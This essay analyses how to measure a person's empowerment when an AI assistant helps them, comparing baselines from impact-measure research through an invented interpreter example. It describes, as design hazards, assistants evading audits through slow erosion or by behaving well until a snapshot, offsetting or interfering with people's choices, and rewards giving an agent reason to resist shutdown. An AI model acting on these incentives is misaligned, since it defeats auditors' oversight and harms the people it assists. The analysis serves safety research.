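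The framework of Heitzig and Potham allows the available actions to depend on the state, so a modeller can remove a phrase from the list when the newcomer forgets it. A newcomer who has let the interpreter do all the talking, and now remembers the phrases for only 2 of the original 4 offices, has 1 bit instead of 2. Alternatively, the modeller can leave the action available and let skill determine how often it succeeds, so that the newcomer's errors lower the score as the unreliable messenger's did.

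Both repairs lower the score when a person loses range or reliability, but not when the person's confusion is consistent. A newcomer who always mixes up the phrases for two offices still gets the full score, as did the messenger who always went to the wrong office.

A goal-attainment measure registers all these losses, provided that its model of the person's behaviour is realistic. In one example from Heitzig and Potham, a person chooses among $k$ options and picks the one they want with probability

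$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person chooses. Suppose the newcomer's $\beta$ for the 4 familiar offices falls from 5 to 1 during a year with the interpreter (both values are invented). The chance of reaching the intended office falls from 98 to 48 per cent. With the exponent $\zeta = 2$, the newcomer's power falls from 1.94 bits to −0.15, slightly less than if they were certain of attaining a single goal. If the state doesn't include skill, channel capacity is 2 bits both times.

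The same paper suggests a more detailed model, in which people sometimes act out of habit and sometimes deliberate, and in which $\beta$ depends on the state. Habit is relevant here because the person may keep turning to the interpreter after it has been removed. Letting $\beta$ depend on the state would give an assistant that maximises the person's power a reason to bring about states in which the person chooses well.

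But the model has to describe the person as they are now. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that results about a modelled person apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. A model fitted to the newcomer's first week would still predict first-week skills after a year of disuse. The state also has to record that the assistant is gone. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, the person's behaviour can reflect the robot's past actions, but it doesn't depend directly on the robot's policy. Without such a record, the simulated newcomer may keep handing requests to an interpreter who isn't there. Finding out how quickly a real person would recover a forgotten skill requires taking the assistant away and observing what happens.

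### Help that exists only while someone gives it

Unaided empowerment rises when the assistant leaves the person with skills or tools. Help or hindrance that ends when the assistant is removed does not affect it. A newcomer with an interpreter therefore has an unaided score of 2 bits, the same as a newcomer with no assistant. Someone who could walk to either office alone has an unaided score of 1 bit even while the coin-tossing messenger is on duty, so the score does not reflect the hindrance.

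The score is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant should behave from day to day. An assistant trained on it alone would have no reason to translate when the newcomer urgently needed a permit, and would have a reason to refuse if the newcomer learned faster without a translation.

The problem is most serious for people who cannot do without help. A paralysed woman might be able to communicate only through a device that follows her eyes and speaks for her. If the device lets her make any of 16 requests to the people around her, she has 4 bits with it and close to 0 without it. Her unaided score is close to 0 whether or not anyone provides the device, so by this score providing it achieves nothing.

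Her scores, 4 bits with the assistant and about 0 without, are also almost the same as those of the newcomer with the gatekeeper. But the gatekeeper deprived the newcomer of 4 offices, while the device took nothing from the woman. Neither the assisted nor the unaided score reflects this difference, because neither includes what the person could do beforehand.

Arguably, the device belongs to the woman as glasses belong to their wearer, and the calculation should leave it in place. In Csaky's terms, the device is an interface. She sets part of it, such as where she looks, and part depends on her surroundings, such as whether the battery is charged. Deleting the device removes this interface but leaves her judgement and wishes intact, so a score near 0 does not measure her abilities in any wider sense. But if we exempt the device, we again have to decide what to delete. If it includes a language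 model that suggests her next words, a modeller could delete the suggestions and keep the eye tracker. She could then still make any of the 16 requests within a day, though perhaps not within a minute. If the device needs AI to interpret her gaze, this division is impossible.

A better reply is to use the unaided score as a limit and something else as the objective. The assistant would try to raise the assisted score, provided the unaided score doesn't fall. The device meets this condition because the woman's unaided score is near 0 before and after, but the gatekeeper fails it because the newcomer's unaided score falls from 2 bits to 0. Heitzig and Potham mention constraining their own measure of human power in a similar way, so that it must not decrease or must not drop below its starting value, but they warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. This could easily happen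 with unaided empowerment, because someone with a progressive illness will be able to do less alone each year, however good the assistant is. Under a fixed limit, that decline would count against the assistant, so the limit has to allow for what the person would have lost anyway.

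## Choosing the moment from which the assistant is absent

Suppose someone with a progressive illness could choose among 8 everyday activities without help when an assistant arrived, and among only 2 a year later. Their unaided empowerment has fallen from 3 bits to 1. If the illness alone would have had the same effect, the assistant has done no damage. If they would have kept all 8 activities without the assistant, perhaps because they would have gone on exercising, it has reduced their unaided empowerment by 2 bits. The unaided score is 1 bit in both cases, because it depends only on what the person could do if the assistant vanished now. To distinguish the cases, we also need to know what the person could do now if the assistant had never been there.

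### Vanished now or never there

Unaided empowerment starts from the actual state. For *never-assisted empowerment*, we go back to the day the assistant arrived, run the model forward to today without it, and compute the capacity from the state in which the model ends up. With both scores and the assisted one, we can split the assistant's total effect in two:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{E}_{\text{assisted}} - \mathcal{E}_{\text{never}}}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{(\mathcal{E}_{\text{assisted}} - \mathcal{E}_{\text{unaided}})}_{\text{reliance gap}} + \underbrace{(\mathcal{E}_{\text{unaided}} - \mathcal{E}_{\text{never}})}_{\text{lasting effect}}$$

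The reliance gap compares two channels from the same state, while the *lasting effect* compares two states, both without the assistant. The unaided score cancels on the right-hand side, so the identity holds for any measure, including goal-attainment power, as long as all three scores use the same date, horizon and list of outcomes. The identity follows from the definitions by simple arithmetic, and no published paper appears to state it for a person and an assistant.

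Suppose a year has passed in the town with 16 offices, and the horizon is still one month. The interpreter's client can reach all 16 offices with help but only 2 alone, having forgotten the phrases for 2 of the original 4. A newcomer without an assistant would have had to get by and learned to handle 8. The total gain is 4 − 3 = 1 bit, the reliance gap is 4 − 1 = 3 bits, and the lasting effect is 1 − 3 = −2 bits. The table adds a teacher whose pupil has learned the phrases for all 16 offices, and the gatekeeper, whose exclusive agreement is still in force.

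| Assistant | Assisted | Unaided | Never assisted | Total gain | Reliance gap | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 4 | 1 | 3 | +1 | 3 | −2 |
| Teacher | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Gatekeeper | 4 | 0 | 3 | +1 | 4 | −3 |

The total gain is the same for all three, so anyone monitoring only that figure would see no difference. *Dependence* here means a negative lasting effect, where the person can now do less without the assistant than if they had never had it. Heitzig and Potham seem to use "dependency" for something closer to a large reliance gap, since they are concerned that the system might fail.

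The woman who speaks through an eye-tracking device has a large reliance gap but no dependence in this sense. Her score without the device is about 0 whether she loses it now or never had it, so its lasting effect is about 0 bits, compared with −3 for the gatekeeper.

When an assistant leaves for good, the reliance gap disappears and the total gain becomes equal to the lasting effect. This can change whether a decision counts as harmful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a common account on which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. If we use influence as a measure of how well off the newcomer is, which is a big assumption, hiring the interpreter does her no harm while the interpreter stays, because the total gain is +1. Once the interpreter leaves, the total gain is −2, and the same decision counts as harmful.

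We could also split the total by starting from the never-assisted newcomer and bringing in the interpreter today. That adds 4 − 3 = 1 bit, and the difference between the two newcomers, both now with an interpreter, is 4 − 4 = 0. This split also adds up to 1 bit, but it doesn't show the effect of the forgotten phrases, because the interpreter makes up for them. The first split is better for assessing what the person would lose.

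### Comparing with the starting state

Estimating never-assisted empowerment requires a guess about a history that didn't happen. Empowerment on arrival is much easier to get, since someone could have recorded it at the time. But using it as the baseline leaves out everything the person would have learned without the assistant. With the 4 offices on arrival as the baseline, the interpreter's client has lost only 1 bit instead of 2, and the teacher gets credit for 2 bits instead of 1.

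Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems faced a similar choice when designing impact measures. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the penalty for side effects into a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. They compare three baselines: the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state that would exist if it had done nothing instead of its last action. Their own deviation measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Heitzig and Potham note that such measures are defined from the agent's perspective and don't measure human capability, so they need some adapting before they can be applied to a person.

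Comparing with the starting state was meant to stop an agent from doing things it couldn't reverse. Its main problem is *interference*, which means that the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When the penalty compared relative reachability with the starting state, the agent removed the sushi, because otherwise the person would eat it and the original state would be out of reach. With either of the other two baselines, the agent left the dish alone almost every time.

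The same thing could happen with a person's empowerment. Suppose the newcomer deliberately cancels a fishing licence, so the fisheries office will no longer deal with them. An assistant required to keep the newcomer's unaided score from falling below its arrival value would have a reason to talk them out of cancelling. If the requirement also ruled out increases, the assistant would have a reason to stop the newcomer from learning.

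### Comparing with a history without the assistant

The second baseline, inaction from the start, removes the reason to interfere, because the person eats the sushi in the comparison history too. It is also the baseline for the lasting effect. This baseline has two versions. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* supposes that nobody ever deployed the agent, while later work supposes that the agent is present but always does nothing.

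The two versions can give different scores. Suppose the town employed a human interpreter and dismissed her when the AI interpreter arrived. If the AI had stood idle all year, the newcomer would have learned to handle 8 offices alone. If the AI had never arrived, the human interpreter would still work there, and the newcomer could reach all 16. The AI's lasting effect is −2 bits in the first version and −3 in the second. The second version seems better here, since the AI's arrival caused the dismissal.

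Inaction from the start creates a different problem, known as *offsetting*. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase breaks in the history without the agent, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back. It didn't put the vase back when the baseline was inaction for a single step.

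This problem carries over to a person if the penalty covers any difference from the never-assisted score, because the teacher then has a reason to take back the lessons, for example by confiscating the newcomer's notes. If the penalty covers only a shortfall, the teacher can leave the newcomer above the baseline without being penalized.

In other cases, we want offsetting. An interpreter penalized for the client's 2-bit shortfall has a reason to teach the missing phrases. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it on the way out, so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase inside. They separate effects that are only a means to the task, like the open door, from effects that are its purpose, like the rescued vase. The agent should undo the first kind but not the second. No baseline they examined makes this distinction, and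 they consider the problem unsolved. In the interpreter's case, the purpose is access to the offices, and the client's lost practice is a by-product worth undoing.

In a 2020 essay that Flo summarised for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Victoria Krakovna argued for using the reward to protect the purpose of the task. If the agent earned a reward for every moment the vase was intact, and not just for moving it, the agent would no longer gain by putting the vase back. In the town example, this would mean rewarding the interpreter every month for the client's assisted empowerment and penalising any dependence. But Lindner and colleagues object that a reward that continues after the task is done gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. The interpreter would have a similar reason to keep the client from dismissing it.

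Old effects are also harder to undo safely. *Low impact agency* warns that reversing changes from long ago may cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on them. A newcomer who has used the interpreter for ten years may have opened a shop that depends on it. Running the shop takes up time that the newcomer, if never assisted, would have spent learning the language, so an assistant trying to restore the never-assisted score might have a reason to obstruct the business.

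These problems concern incentives, so they matter most when the score is used to train or constrain the assistant. An auditor who only measures the lasting effect gives the assistant no reason to interfere or offset, unless the result affects how the assistant is treated. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws a related distinction between the baseline in research on side effects, which is used to measure impact and constrain behaviour, and its own baseline value, which is a standard for judging performance.

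An auditor does, however, have to account for swapped options. Krakovna and colleagues briefly consider penalising a fall in empowerment relative to a baseline, but object that the score can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. If their agent destroyed the sushi and put a vase in its place, its empowerment might not change. Likewise, the newcomer might have learned the phrases for 4 extra offices alone, but for 4 different offices with a teacher. The newcomer can handle 8 offices in either case, so the lasting effect is 0 bits, even if the hospital is one of the offices they could have handled only by learning alone.

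Relative reachability would register this loss because it compares outcomes one at a time. Ignoring delay, the newcomer has lost 4 of the 16 offices, an average loss of 0.25, and the 4 gained do not offset this. Goal-attainment capability allows the same comparison goal by goal. A report that gives a lasting effect in bits could therefore add a list of what the person has lost. The list would also show whether an assistant had made up for a loss with options nobody wanted.

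### Comparing one step at a time

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, to prevent offsetting. This baseline penalizes the agent once for each effect and never for doing nothing. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the vase would stay intact if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

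For a person, we could compare the unaided score at the end of each month, $U_t$, with the score they would have had if the assistant had been idle for that month only, $U_t^{\varnothing}$. Adding up the differences over $T$ months gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (U_t - U_t^{\varnothing}) = (U_T - U_0) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} (U_t^{\varnothing} - U_{t-1})$$

The last sum adds up the changes that would have happened in each month without help, with each month starting from the actual state. Suppose the newcomer needs three months of continuous practice to learn the phrases for one more office. In a single month without the interpreter, they would keep the phrases they had but learn no new ones, so every term in this sum is 0. The stepwise effects over the year then add up to 1 − 2 = −1 bit. The stepwise comparison leaves out the same bit of forgone learning as the comparison with the starting state, because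 one month is too short for the learning to happen.

The single-step comparison can also miss delayed effects. Suppose the gatekeeper signs its agreement in March, and the agreement takes effect in September. The March comparison shows no loss because the newcomer's influence over the coming month is unchanged. The September comparison shows none either, because the newcomer loses access to the offices whether or not the gatekeeper is idle that month. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can permanently disable its off-switch at either of two steps. If it does so at the first step, the single-step comparison gives a penalty of 1 instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount of $\gamma = 0.996$.

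The usual remedy is to project both states forward with the agent idle and compare the later results. This would penalize the gatekeeper for the agreement in March. But the penalty would be the same whether or not the gatekeeper cancelled the agreement in July, so it would have no further reason to cancel. Krakovna's essay makes this point with a car that accelerates towards a red light. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and after that it has no reason to brake. A baseline of inaction from the start does give it a reason to brake, because the car never moved in that history.

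*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (Armstrong, 2020) raises the further objection that an agent under a stepwise penalty would accept a loss to restrict its own later choices. Armstrong's follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), traces the problem to penalties that optimise over the agent's own possible policies, not to the fresh comparison at each step. The person's unaided score optimises only over the person's actions, so this source of inconsistency shouldn't arise.

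Researchers still use the stepwise baseline despite these problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for much the same reasons as Turner and colleagues. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* cites stepwise relative reachability as an inspiration for its measure of disempowerment. This citation is the closest published link between this research and human empowerment, but the paper applies its measure to bystanders and doesn't compare different moments for removing the assistant.

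### Slow erosion

A step-by-step check is especially unreliable when it allows a tolerance, and some tolerance is hard to avoid because estimated scores fluctuate. An assistant that lowers the person's unaided score by 0.05 bit every month, compared with a month without it, would pass every check by an auditor who accepts monthly losses of up to 0.1 bit. If the score would otherwise have stayed the same, the person would lose 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 bits over two years. Someone who could once handle 16 offices alone could then handle only about 7.

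A limit on the running total would catch this in the third month, when the loss reaches 0.15 bit. *All’s Well That Ends Well* (2022) takes a similar approach to side effects, with a penalty whose size depends only on the agent's final impact. Applied to a person, let $d_t$ be the shortfall in month $t$ compared with the never-assisted score. Each month, the assistant pays $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$, discounted by $\gamma^t$. The intermediate terms cancel, and with no shortfall at the start the total is

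$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t) = \gamma^T d_T$$

An assistant that reduces a person's empowerment by 1.2 bits in small steps therefore receives the same penalty as one that does so all at once. However, the penalty depends only on the final month, so an assistant could leave someone helpless for most of the two years without being penalized if the person recovered by then.

A more recent method wouldn't necessarily help. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps a baseline action but adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. If "undesirable" meant a loss of more than 0.1 bit in a month, none of the 24 months here would count, so the guarantee would hold even though the person lost 1.2 bits in total.

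An audit can also miss slow erosion if its starting date is too late. After a year with the interpreter, the client has forgotten 2 offices, and an audit that starts then counts the loss as part of the client's original condition. A company could get the same result by treating each monthly update as a new assistant. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which sets out a way to price the side effects of AI agents, deals with a similar problem by writing the default action into the contract, so that the operator can't choose a more favourable one after seeing the price. An audit of a person's empowerment could likewise fix the starting date and the meaning of "never present" in advance.

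### How far back the comparison can go

A comparison that goes back to the assistant's arrival catches slow erosion of empowerment, but the history without the assistant becomes less certain every year. *Low impact agency* notes that even lifting a finger can eventually change the weather and who is born, and any estimate of that history relies on an imperfect model of the world. Measuring empowerment avoids some of this noise, because rain on a different day rarely changes how many offices the newcomer can reach. But other accidents matter a great deal. Without the interpreter, the newcomer might have married someone local and become fluent, or left town after a month.

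Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories, an idea they credit to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, though they knew of no method that had implemented it. The newcomer would then have a range of possible never-assisted scores. Suppose that after ten years the model gives a 50 per cent chance of 4 bits, a 30 per cent chance of 3 bits and a 20 per cent chance of 1 bit. The average is 3.1 bits. We average the scores and not the channels because in each history the newcomer would know which phrases they had learned. If the actual client has 3 bits without the interpreter, the average lasting effect is −0.1 bit, but the effect on this particular person could be −1, 0 or +2 bits. Data on similar people who never had an assistant could improve the probabilities, but couldn't show which history this person would have had.

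A compromise is to restart the comparison at fixed intervals, such as once a year. The auditor would then have to imagine only one year without the assistant, and an erosion of 0.05 bit a month would add up to 0.6 bit over the year, well above the tolerance. *Low impact agency* considers a similar compromise for side effects, because it would give an agent a reason to undo recent changes but not old ones.

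The yearly effects don't add up to the lasting effect, though. In the second year, the interpreter's client starts with 2 offices. If a year without the interpreter always adds 4, they would have had 6 offices, or about 2.58 bits, instead of 1 bit. The second year's effect is therefore about −1.58 bits, and the two years sum to −3.58. But a newcomer who had never had an interpreter would have had 12 offices, or about 3.58 bits, so the true lasting effect is −2.58. Each office adds more bits when the person has few, so adding the yearly effects overstates the loss. It would be better to report them separately, alongside the score on arrival.

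Even a perfect model of one person's alternative history can miss a loss that many people share. Suppose most newcomers now use interpreters, and the offices have stopped dealing with anyone who struggles with the language. The offices would turn this newcomer away even if they had never used an interpreter. Their never-assisted score would therefore be just as low as their unaided one, and the lasting effect would be 0. The same calculation gives 0 for every other newcomer. The loss appears only if we remove interpreters from everyone's history, which also changes how the offices behave and makes the comparison even more uncertain.

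## Scoring the person with the assistant held to a fixed policy

A baseline that keeps the assistant but holds it to a *fixed policy* needs much less guesswork than one that reconstructs ten years without an assistant. A fixed policy is a rule for the assistant's behaviour that doesn't change over the horizon of the score. The choice of rule matters a great deal, because the same newcomer can score anywhere from 0 to 4 bits under different rules.

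### Freezing the policy or freezing the actions

A policy assigns an action to every state, including states in which the newcomer has just asked for something. If we freeze the interpreter's policy, it stops learning but still answers requests, so the newcomer can reach all 16 offices and has 4 bits of empowerment. If we freeze its actions instead, it repeats the sentences it spoke yesterday. Suppose it spoke them at one of the 4 offices the newcomer can handle alone. They don't help at the other 12, so the newcomer is limited to those 4 offices and has 2 bits.

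With a frozen policy, we average over the assistant's actions as for assisted empowerment, but use the frozen rule. With frozen actions, there is nothing to average over. If $b_t$ is the prerecorded action for step $t$, the channel is

$$p_{\text{actions}}(s' \mid s, a_H) = P(s' \mid s, a_H, b_t)$$

A request becomes part of the state $s$, so under a frozen policy it can change what the interpreter does next, and the score includes the person's control through the interpreter. The score excludes this control if the interpreter's actions are frozen instead, because the request can't change them.

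For an assistant that never learns, the frozen-policy score is the same as assisted empowerment, so the interpreter and the gatekeeper still tie at 4 bits. Freezing the policy is useful when the assistant changes. Suppose a new interpreter knows the vocabulary of 8 offices and would learn the rest from the newcomer's requests during the month. The assisted score is 4 bits and the score with the policy frozen on the first day is 3, so the extra bit comes from what the interpreter learns later. A frozen version also helps explain a drop in the score after a software update. If restoring the old version in the model restores the score, the update caused the drop.

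The frozen policy must not depend on goals the person hasn't expressed. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute goal-attainment power, they vary the simulated human's goal but keep the robot's policy fixed, and the robot has no access to the goal. If the simulated interpreter could look up the newcomer's goal, the newcomer would get credit for requests they never made.

Frozen actions don't always remove the assistant's help, either. The robot with the board of seven switches has only two actions. One makes the switches respond to the human, and the other makes the four goals respond. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two policies that each repeat one of these actions, and what the human can control depends on which action is repeated. As a simpler example, a robot that holds a door open all day doesn't react to anybody, but it still lets people through.

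### Choosing a default

A scorer who doesn't use the assistant's real policy must choose a default policy to replace it. The table gives the scores in the invented town for five possible defaults. These scores apply when the interpreter speaks one of 16 phrases on each visit, clerks ignore phrases meant for another office, and the gatekeeper's exclusive agreement is in force.

| What the assistant does during the month | Newcomer with the interpreter | Newcomer with the gatekeeper |
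|---|---|---|
| Follows a snapshot of its current policy | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Does nothing | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Acts at random | 2.06 bits | 0 bits |
| Follows its average behaviour, ignoring the current request | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Takes the worst action it is permitted to take | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A policy of **doing nothing** requires the modeller to mark one action as inactivity. An assistant that maximises the person's score under this default has an incentive to leave things in a state that lasts without its help, such as an unlocked door. But the default can be badly misleading when the assistant is in the middle of a task.

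Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 110 km/h, and the passenger, who can also drive, can tell it to take any of 8 exits. The passenger has 3 bits of empowerment. If the driving system does nothing, the car neither steers nor brakes, and it leaves the road at the next bend before the passenger can take the wheel. Every instruction leads to the same outcome, so the score is 0 bits. If the car is parked when the system goes idle, the passenger can drive to any of the 8 exits and has 3 bits. The passenger's driving ability is the same in both cases. The loss at speed reflects the danger of an abrupt failure, which is worth measuring separately.

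A system could also influence this score through the situations it gets into. If it were rewarded for the difference between the passenger's actual score and the score when the system does nothing, it would gain by driving fast, because doing nothing is disastrous only at speed. A more sensible default would be to slow down, hand over the wheel and then do nothing. This default has to be a policy rather than a fixed action, because a safe handover depends on the traffic. A developer who wants the passenger to look independent could write a policy with a much smoother handover than a real failure would allow.

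**A random action** is less neutral than it seems because it depends on the modeller's list of actions. With 16 phrases, a random one suits an unfamiliar office once in 16 visits, which adds only 0.06 bits to what the newcomer could do alone. Adding a thousand useless phrases to the list would remove almost all of this gain. An assistant could therefore change the score by acquiring or giving up tools. This default also favours surroundings where mistakes do little damage. In the car, random steering would probably be worse than none.

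The score from **a snapshot** depends on which version of the assistant a developer or auditor chooses. It includes whatever that version does for the person, even help that would stop if the assistant left. An assistant that could tell when the auditor takes the snapshot might behave well until then and change afterwards. If the change is already part of the policy, such as a rule that takes effect in July, the score reflects it only when the horizon extends beyond July.

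**Average behaviour** means the assistant's usual mix of actions, drawn without regard to the current request. The person's habits largely determine this mix. If the newcomer has only ever asked for help at the hospital, one of the 12 unfamiliar offices, the interpreter always speaks the hospital phrase. The newcomer can then reach 5 offices, for a score of 2.32 bits. If past requests were spread evenly over all 16 offices, the score would be 2.06 bits, as with random phrases. The interpreter could therefore raise the score by steering the newcomer towards one unfamiliar office, even though this would hardly give them more control.

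**The worst permitted action** depends on who decides what the assistant may do. An unrestricted interpreter could tell every clerk that the newcomer has withdrawn the request, which would leave the newcomer with 0 bits of empowerment. The assistant can raise this score by giving up the ability to take such actions.

### Difference rewards and COMA

Research on teams of learning agents uses a similar substitution. When a whole team receives one reward, an agent can't easily tell whether its own action contributed to it. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed *difference rewards* to deal with this. Agent $i$ receives

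$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

where $G$ is the team's reward, $a_i$ the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ the actions of the others and $c_i$ a default action. If the team would have done just as well with the default, the agent receives nothing. The second term doesn't contain $a_i$, so for given actions of the others, the action that maximises $D_i$ also maximises $G$.

Computing the second term usually requires a simulator or an estimate of $G$, and someone has to choose $c_i$. COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaces the default with an average over the agent's own policy:

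$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid \tau_i)\, Q(s, a'_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $Q$ is a learned estimate of the team's future reward, and $\tau_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far. With $Q$, one can evaluate every alternative action without running new simulations.

The same basic idea applies to a person and an assistant. We replace the assistant's behaviour with a default, leave the rest of the model unchanged and subtract one score from the other. But the choice of default matters much less in team training. Changing $c_i$ doesn't change which action maximises $D_i$, and COMA's average makes the learning signal less noisy without changing the expected direction of learning. When we measure the person's influence, the score under the default is part of the result. The newcomer with the interpreter has 2 bits if the default is silence and 0 if it is obstruction.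 A default that works well in team training may therefore be a poor choice for measuring empowerment.

Both methods also hold the other agents' actions at what they actually were. Empowerment is about everything the person *could* do, so the person's actions have to vary in both terms of the subtraction. COMA also replaces only one action, after which every agent returns to its current policy. If an interpreter missed one sentence and then went back to work, the newcomer's score for the month would stay at or near 4 bits.

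COMA's average also doesn't work if we apply it directly to capacities. As with the coin-tossing messenger, a scorer has to average the channels first and then compute the capacity of the averaged channel.

### Planning for the worst permitted action

The worst permitted action has a more limited role in the work of Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They use it to predict how a person will behave, and then compute the person's power with the robot's actual policy. With one person and one robot, their equation (1) becomes

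$$Q_h^m(s,g,a_h) = \min_{a_r \in \mathcal{A}_r(s)} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[U_h(s',g) + \gamma_h V_h^m(s',g)\right]$$

This is the value that the modelled person attaches to action $a_h$ when pursuing goal $g$. The set $\mathcal{A}_r(s)$ contains the actions that the robot's commitments still allow. $U_h$ is 1 if the next state attains the goal and 0 otherwise, and $V_h^m$ is what the person expects afterwards if they keep planning equally cautiously. (With several people, the equation also averages over what the person expects the others to do.)

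The estimates $Q_h^m$ determine the person's modelled behaviour $\pi_h$. The power score then applies the goal-attainment measure described earlier to this behaviour and the robot's actual policy. A robot that behaves well can therefore leave the person with little power if the person doesn't know how it will behave and so plans badly.

In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can do task A or task B, and the person wants one of them. The robot may commit to doing A when the person presses button 1 and B when they press button 2. If the person always presses the right button, they are certain to get whichever task they want, and the score is 1 bit. If the robot just does A without asking, the person can get only A, and the score is 0 bits.

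The robot could also plan the same responses without labelling the buttons. The worst permitted response to either button is then the unwanted task, so both look equally bad to the modelled person, who presses one at random. Each goal has a 50 per cent chance, and with $\zeta = 2$ the score is $\log_2(2 \times 0.25) = -1$ bit. Labelling the buttons therefore raises the score by 2 bits, even though it doesn't change what they do. If the person is so careless that their chance $p$ of pressing the right labelled button is below about 71 per cent, $2p^2$ is less than 1, and the score is higher if the robot picks a task itself.

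Heitzig and Potham say they assume the worst case because of the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. A binding commitment removes actions from $\mathcal{A}_r(s)$, and the minimum over a smaller set is never lower. The robot can therefore make the person's plans more effective without knowing their goal. Assuming the worst case also lets the robot's designers compute the person's behaviour before the robot's policy. Otherwise each would depend on the other, and there might be several solutions.

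The same reasoning applies to a person and a robot who meet on a road. If the robot doesn't commit to a side, the modelled person is about equally likely to drive on either side, and they may collide. If the robot commits to one side, the person can choose the same side. Where people usually drive on the right, the robot will tend to commit to the right.

Heitzig and Potham note that the result in the two-button example doesn't depend on taking the minimum, because both buttons would still look the same to a person who averaged over the permitted responses. The two rules differ for a commitment that only withholds help. Suppose the interpreter binds itself never to speak at the hospital. A newcomer who already expected the worst there has no reason to change plans, while one who averaged over the possibilities would now expect less. Under either rule, the power score falls if the interpreter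 would otherwise have helped, because the score uses its actual policy.

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham drop the minimum from their core equations but prove a similar result about commitments. They assume a perfectly rational person who gives some probability to every action the robot hasn't ruled out, and whose goals don't concern the commitment itself. A robot that fully maximises the long-term power score then does at least as well by committing from the start to the policy it would follow anyway. The robot behaves the same way, but the person can plan with accurate knowledge of its behaviour.

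Heitzig and Potham add that a robot maximising channel capacity would gain nothing by committing, because capacity doesn't depend on what the person believes. The person has 1 bit of capacity whether or not the buttons are labelled. In practice, a robot can't explain every detail of a complicated policy. For a robot with only a few buttons, they suggest dividing the possible goals into groups and labelling each button with a policy that suits one group.

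### Using the worst case as the score

A more cautious scorer, who doesn't want the person to depend on the assistant's goodwill, could use the worst case in the score itself. This is a different measure from Heitzig and Potham's. For channel capacity, it would be

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{worst}}(s) = \min_{\pi_R \in \Pi(s)} \mathcal{E}(s \mid \pi_R)$$

where $\Pi(s)$ contains every policy that the assistant's commitments allow. Suppose the interpreter can make one of two commitments, and that in practice it always translates faithfully.

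| The interpreter's commitment | Score with its actual policy | Unaided score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| To stay silent unless asked | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| To translate every request faithfully | 4 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |

In the first row, the worst-case score is below the unaided score because the interpreter can not only stop helping but also obstruct the newcomer, for example by telling clerks that the newcomer has withdrawn a request. The promise to stay silent protects the 4 offices that the newcomer can handle alone, but the interpreter might still mistranslate at the other 12. Only the promise to translate faithfully adds those 12 to the worst-case score. If an assistant is allowed to do nothing, and doing nothing has the same effect as being absent, the worst-case score can't be higher than the unaided score.

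This measure gives an assistant a strong reason to make commitments, but it gives no credit for help that the assistant could withhold. The newcomer scores 2 bits with an interpreter that has committed to permanent silence, but 0 with one that helps every day without any commitment. In the 2025 paper's small grid test, a robot trained on the actual-policy score fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a simulated person's way in all five training runs. Under a worst-case score, moving aside would count for little unless the robot could not return and block the doorway.

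The worst-case score may be close to 0 for a capable assistant, almost regardless of how the assistant behaves. An assistant that can send email and make payments in someone's name could probably cancel most of that person's plans. So the score would hardly distinguish a careful assistant from a reckless one, but it would still show which restrictions on an assistant's access would protect the person most.

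The worst case also depends on the measure. For the robot with the switchboard, the action that makes all four goals attainable would be the worse one under a worst-case rule based on channel capacity, while the switchboard would be worse under a rule based on goal attainment.

With goal attainment, the scorer also has to decide whether to take the minimum separately for each goal. In the unlabelled buttons example, the worst response to a person who wants one task is to do the other. If we take the minimum for each goal, neither is attainable and the score is minus infinity. But the robot always does one of the two tasks and can't see which one the person wants, so no single policy could block both goals every time. The worst single policy does each task half the time, which gives a score of −1 bit.

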